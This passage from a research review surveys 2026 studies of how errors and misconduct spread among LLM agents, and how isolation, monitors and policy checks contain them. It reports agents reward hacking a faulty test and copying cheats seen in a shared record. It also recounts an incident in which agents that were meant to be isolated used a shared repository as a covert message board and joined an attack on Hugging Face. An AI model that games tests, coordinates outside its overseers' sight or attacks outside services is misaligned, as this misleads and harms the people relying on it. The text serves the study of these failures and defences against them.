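Agents at hubs can also help overturn what a group has already agreed on. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) reports experiments in which agents settled on a shared convention. Overturning that convention always took no more agents at hubs than at random positions, and no more at random positions than at poorly connected ones.

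A central coordinator can still keep errors from spreading, since it sees every agent's work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* measured how different arrangements amplify errors, and *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) quotes factors of 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for agents with a central coordinator. In the five-part job example, a coordinator that caught 80% of mistakes would lower the failure rate from 23% to about 5%. But the evidence that error amplification determines overall performance is weak. In the 2025 scaling study's statistical model, one measure of amplification had no clear relation to performance.

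A central supervisor therefore works well when workers make occasional mistakes and the supervisor is reliable, but it gives an even greater advantage to an attacker who can reach the supervisor.

### Agents that copy cheating

The largest experiments on spread between agents concern cheating, which is harder to dismiss as an honest mistake. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of them copies of gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. Its instructions were not to bypass tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and report the problem if it could not finish. An agent counted as cheating if it broke these rules to pass the faulty test.

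When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of everyone's code from the previous round, with each piece of code marked "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Agents also cheated when they had no example to copy. A third of the agents in these teams cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 agents working alone with that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and instructions without the sentence.

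Rejecting a cheat often failed to stop later agents from cheating. In one experiment, 96% of agents copied an accepted cheat, and 68% still copied it when the record added that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the agent that cheated. In another, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record cheated too.

One explanation is that agents treat acceptance as permission, and their written reasoning often cited the acceptance. Another is that the cheat shows them how to pass a test that no correct solution can pass. Rejecting the cheat removes the permission, but the working code stays in the record for everyone to read.

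Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Vaid didn't assign cheating neighbours at random, so the experiments with planted records are stronger evidence that seeing a cheat makes agents copy it.

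Vaid also varied how the agents were linked, which bears directly on modularity. In some networks, an agent's neighbours were also linked to each other, while in others the links were random. Cheating reached 26% of agents in the clustered networks and 34% in the random ones. The springtail experiments would suggest a difference in this direction, but Vaid's study had too few networks to detect it reliably.

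The choice of model mattered more than how the agents were linked. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Its susceptibility to this cheat was effectively zero, so no arrangement of links could have made the cheat spread among copies of it. That may not hold for other cheats or models. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes experiments in which small open models that had learned to cheat passed the habit to stronger models through code and shared memory. Vaid notes that in that study an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

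### Predicting spread from single agents

If a team's behaviour depended only on how each agent responds to errors and on who reads whose work, an engineer could test the agents one at a time and calculate the rest. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, tried this with six kinds of team and three Qwen models. Their method has three steps:

1. Run the same task with and without a planted error, and have another model score how much each agent's input and output changed.
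2. Use these scores to estimate how strongly each agent passes on different kinds of error.
3. Combine the estimates along the paths that messages take through the team.

If a researcher agent passes on 60% of an error and a writer agent passes on half of what it receives, the method predicts that 30% of the error reaches the final answer. The 60% and 50% figures resemble the agents' gains, but they describe typical responses rather than the worst case, so they are of little use for predicting the effect of an attacker who searches for the most damaging message.

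The predictions ranked conditions by vulnerability quite well. Their rank correlation with measured vulnerability averaged 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect ranking, compared with 0.47 for a method that ignored the individual agents. Predictions of the size of the change improved only slightly, with an average error of 0.23 instead of 0.25. The method is therefore more useful for finding a team's weak points than for certifying that a team is safe.

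It also helped to find faults. When the researchers disabled part of the team, their method identified the right agent 77% of the time, compared with 43% for choosing the agent whose behaviour changed most. The agent that changes most has often just received bad output from another agent.

In the same experiments, an error in the material that all agents read lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model. An error given to one agent lowered it by about 2 to 4 points. Separating the agents can help with an error given to one of them, but an error in a shared document reaches every agent without passing between them.

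### How far do errors travel before anyone notices?

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems from two public collections, using a language model to trace each failure to the earliest error that led to it. The median error occurred 18% of the way through a run, and the median gap before its effect became visible was 67% of the run's length. Before then, agents typically reused the wrong information five times, often first as one agent's belief, then as a message and finally as an action.

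In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. In most of these runs, the contradiction was in an agent's input, but the agent never mentioned it. In others, an agent acknowledged the problem and carried on. For example, a checking agent noted that some distances to gyms were simulated but still reported the gyms as verified.

An agent or tool flagged a deviation in 31% of the runs, but no response fully removed the wrong information. Agents often made a new plan based on the same belief as the old one. Restoring the affected agent to its state before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In most of the others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so the agent would have repeated the error.

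All of these runs failed, so they can't show how often teams notice and correct errors in time. If a team had corrected its error, the run would probably have succeeded and been left out of the collection. No human has checked the model's annotations yet, but in the runs where a human had already labeled the step where the error began, the model's choice was within one step of that label 59% of the time.

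### Which isolation measures work?

Putting agents in separate environments doesn't isolate them if they share a resource. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident from July 2026, when OpenAI was running internal cybersecurity tests with agents that were supposed to have no contact with each other. The agents all had legitimate access to a shared software repository and used it as a message board. OpenAI stopped the experiments and wiped the repository, but within two days new agents had built another board. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it, and about 700 joined an attack on the website Hugging Face.

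*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys proposed protections between agents, including separate memories, guard agents that inspect other agents' work, and monitors that look for unusual message patterns. Researchers have measured the effects of several protections like these, though mostly on small or artificial tasks.

In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) built a team in which one agent approved actions and another carried them out on a database of emails. They then replaced the approving agent with a program that approved everything. All the unsafe actions went through without protection, but none did when a policy check outside the agents ran before each action, even though the approving agent was still compromised.

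A signed token from the approving agent added nothing when the attacker had the signing key, because the attacker could sign any approval. In that case, all the protection came from the policy check, a fixed list of allowed actions that agreed with the correct answer on all 60 test tasks. The experiment therefore shows that such a check can enforce a good policy, but not that good policies are easy to write. CaMeL relies on similar checks in ordinary code.

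Xie and colleagues placed a filter between agents. It split each message into separate claims, compared them with claims it had already confirmed, and sent contradictory ones back for correction. The filter kept the final result free of the planted error in 89% to 94% of runs, depending on how many doubtful claims it verified, compared with 32% when agents only reviewed their own work. The strictest setting used about 58,000 tokens per successful run, while self-review used about 13,000.

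Detection without blocking did little to stop errors from spreading. In a test of the strict setting, only 3.1% of results were uninfected when the filter could not block claims, compared with 2.2% with no filter. This fits Vaid's finding that agents copy cheats marked as rejected. Putting a warning label on a bad message may not be enough if the next agent can still read it.

Warnings reduced cheating in some of Vaid's experiments, depending on when and where they appeared. In the networks of 256 agents, cheating was at 12% after three rounds when honest agents gave warnings, compared with 30% without them. When the record had no labels, a warning in the team chat reduced cheating to 20%, but after the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite the same warning. A note in the shared record made almost no difference.

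Replacing the agent between tasks also seemed to reduce cheating. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, even though the new problem's record was empty. When fresh agents took over with only the first agents' notes, 39% cheated, close to the 32% for agents that had started with an empty record.

Once several agents have read bad information, stopping its source is not enough to keep the error from spreading. Zhan and colleagues built a system that records which agent read which output. After an alert, the system uses this record to pause only the affected work. They tested it in a smart home where a planning agent issued a faulty schedule. An assistant used the schedule to answer questions and control a lamp, while an unrelated agent controlled other devices. The table shows averages over five runs for alerts that came either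 before the assistant read the schedule (early) or 15 seconds after the assistant began work (late).

| Response to the alert | Wrong lamp commands, early | Wrong lamp commands, late | Correct answers, early | Unrelated commands, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 20 | 13 | 0 | 10 |
| Reject the schedule | 0 | 13 | 45 | 10 |
| Stop the faulty agent's team | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Block all devices | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
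| Trace and pause affected work | 0 | 0 | 9 | 10 |

Rejecting the schedule was the best response to an early alert, stopping the wrong commands and keeping all 45 answers correct. When the alert came late, rejecting it stopped none of them. Tracing worked in both cases, but in the late case it did no better than stopping the whole team, because everything the assistant did by then depended on the schedule. In other tests, tracing preserved 68 to 96 percentage points more of the healthy work than alternatives that also stopped every faulty action.

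The system assumes that agents can't communicate outside the recorded channels and don't try to evade it. It also needs an alert that correctly identifies where the fault started, but more than two thirds of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied produced no alert.
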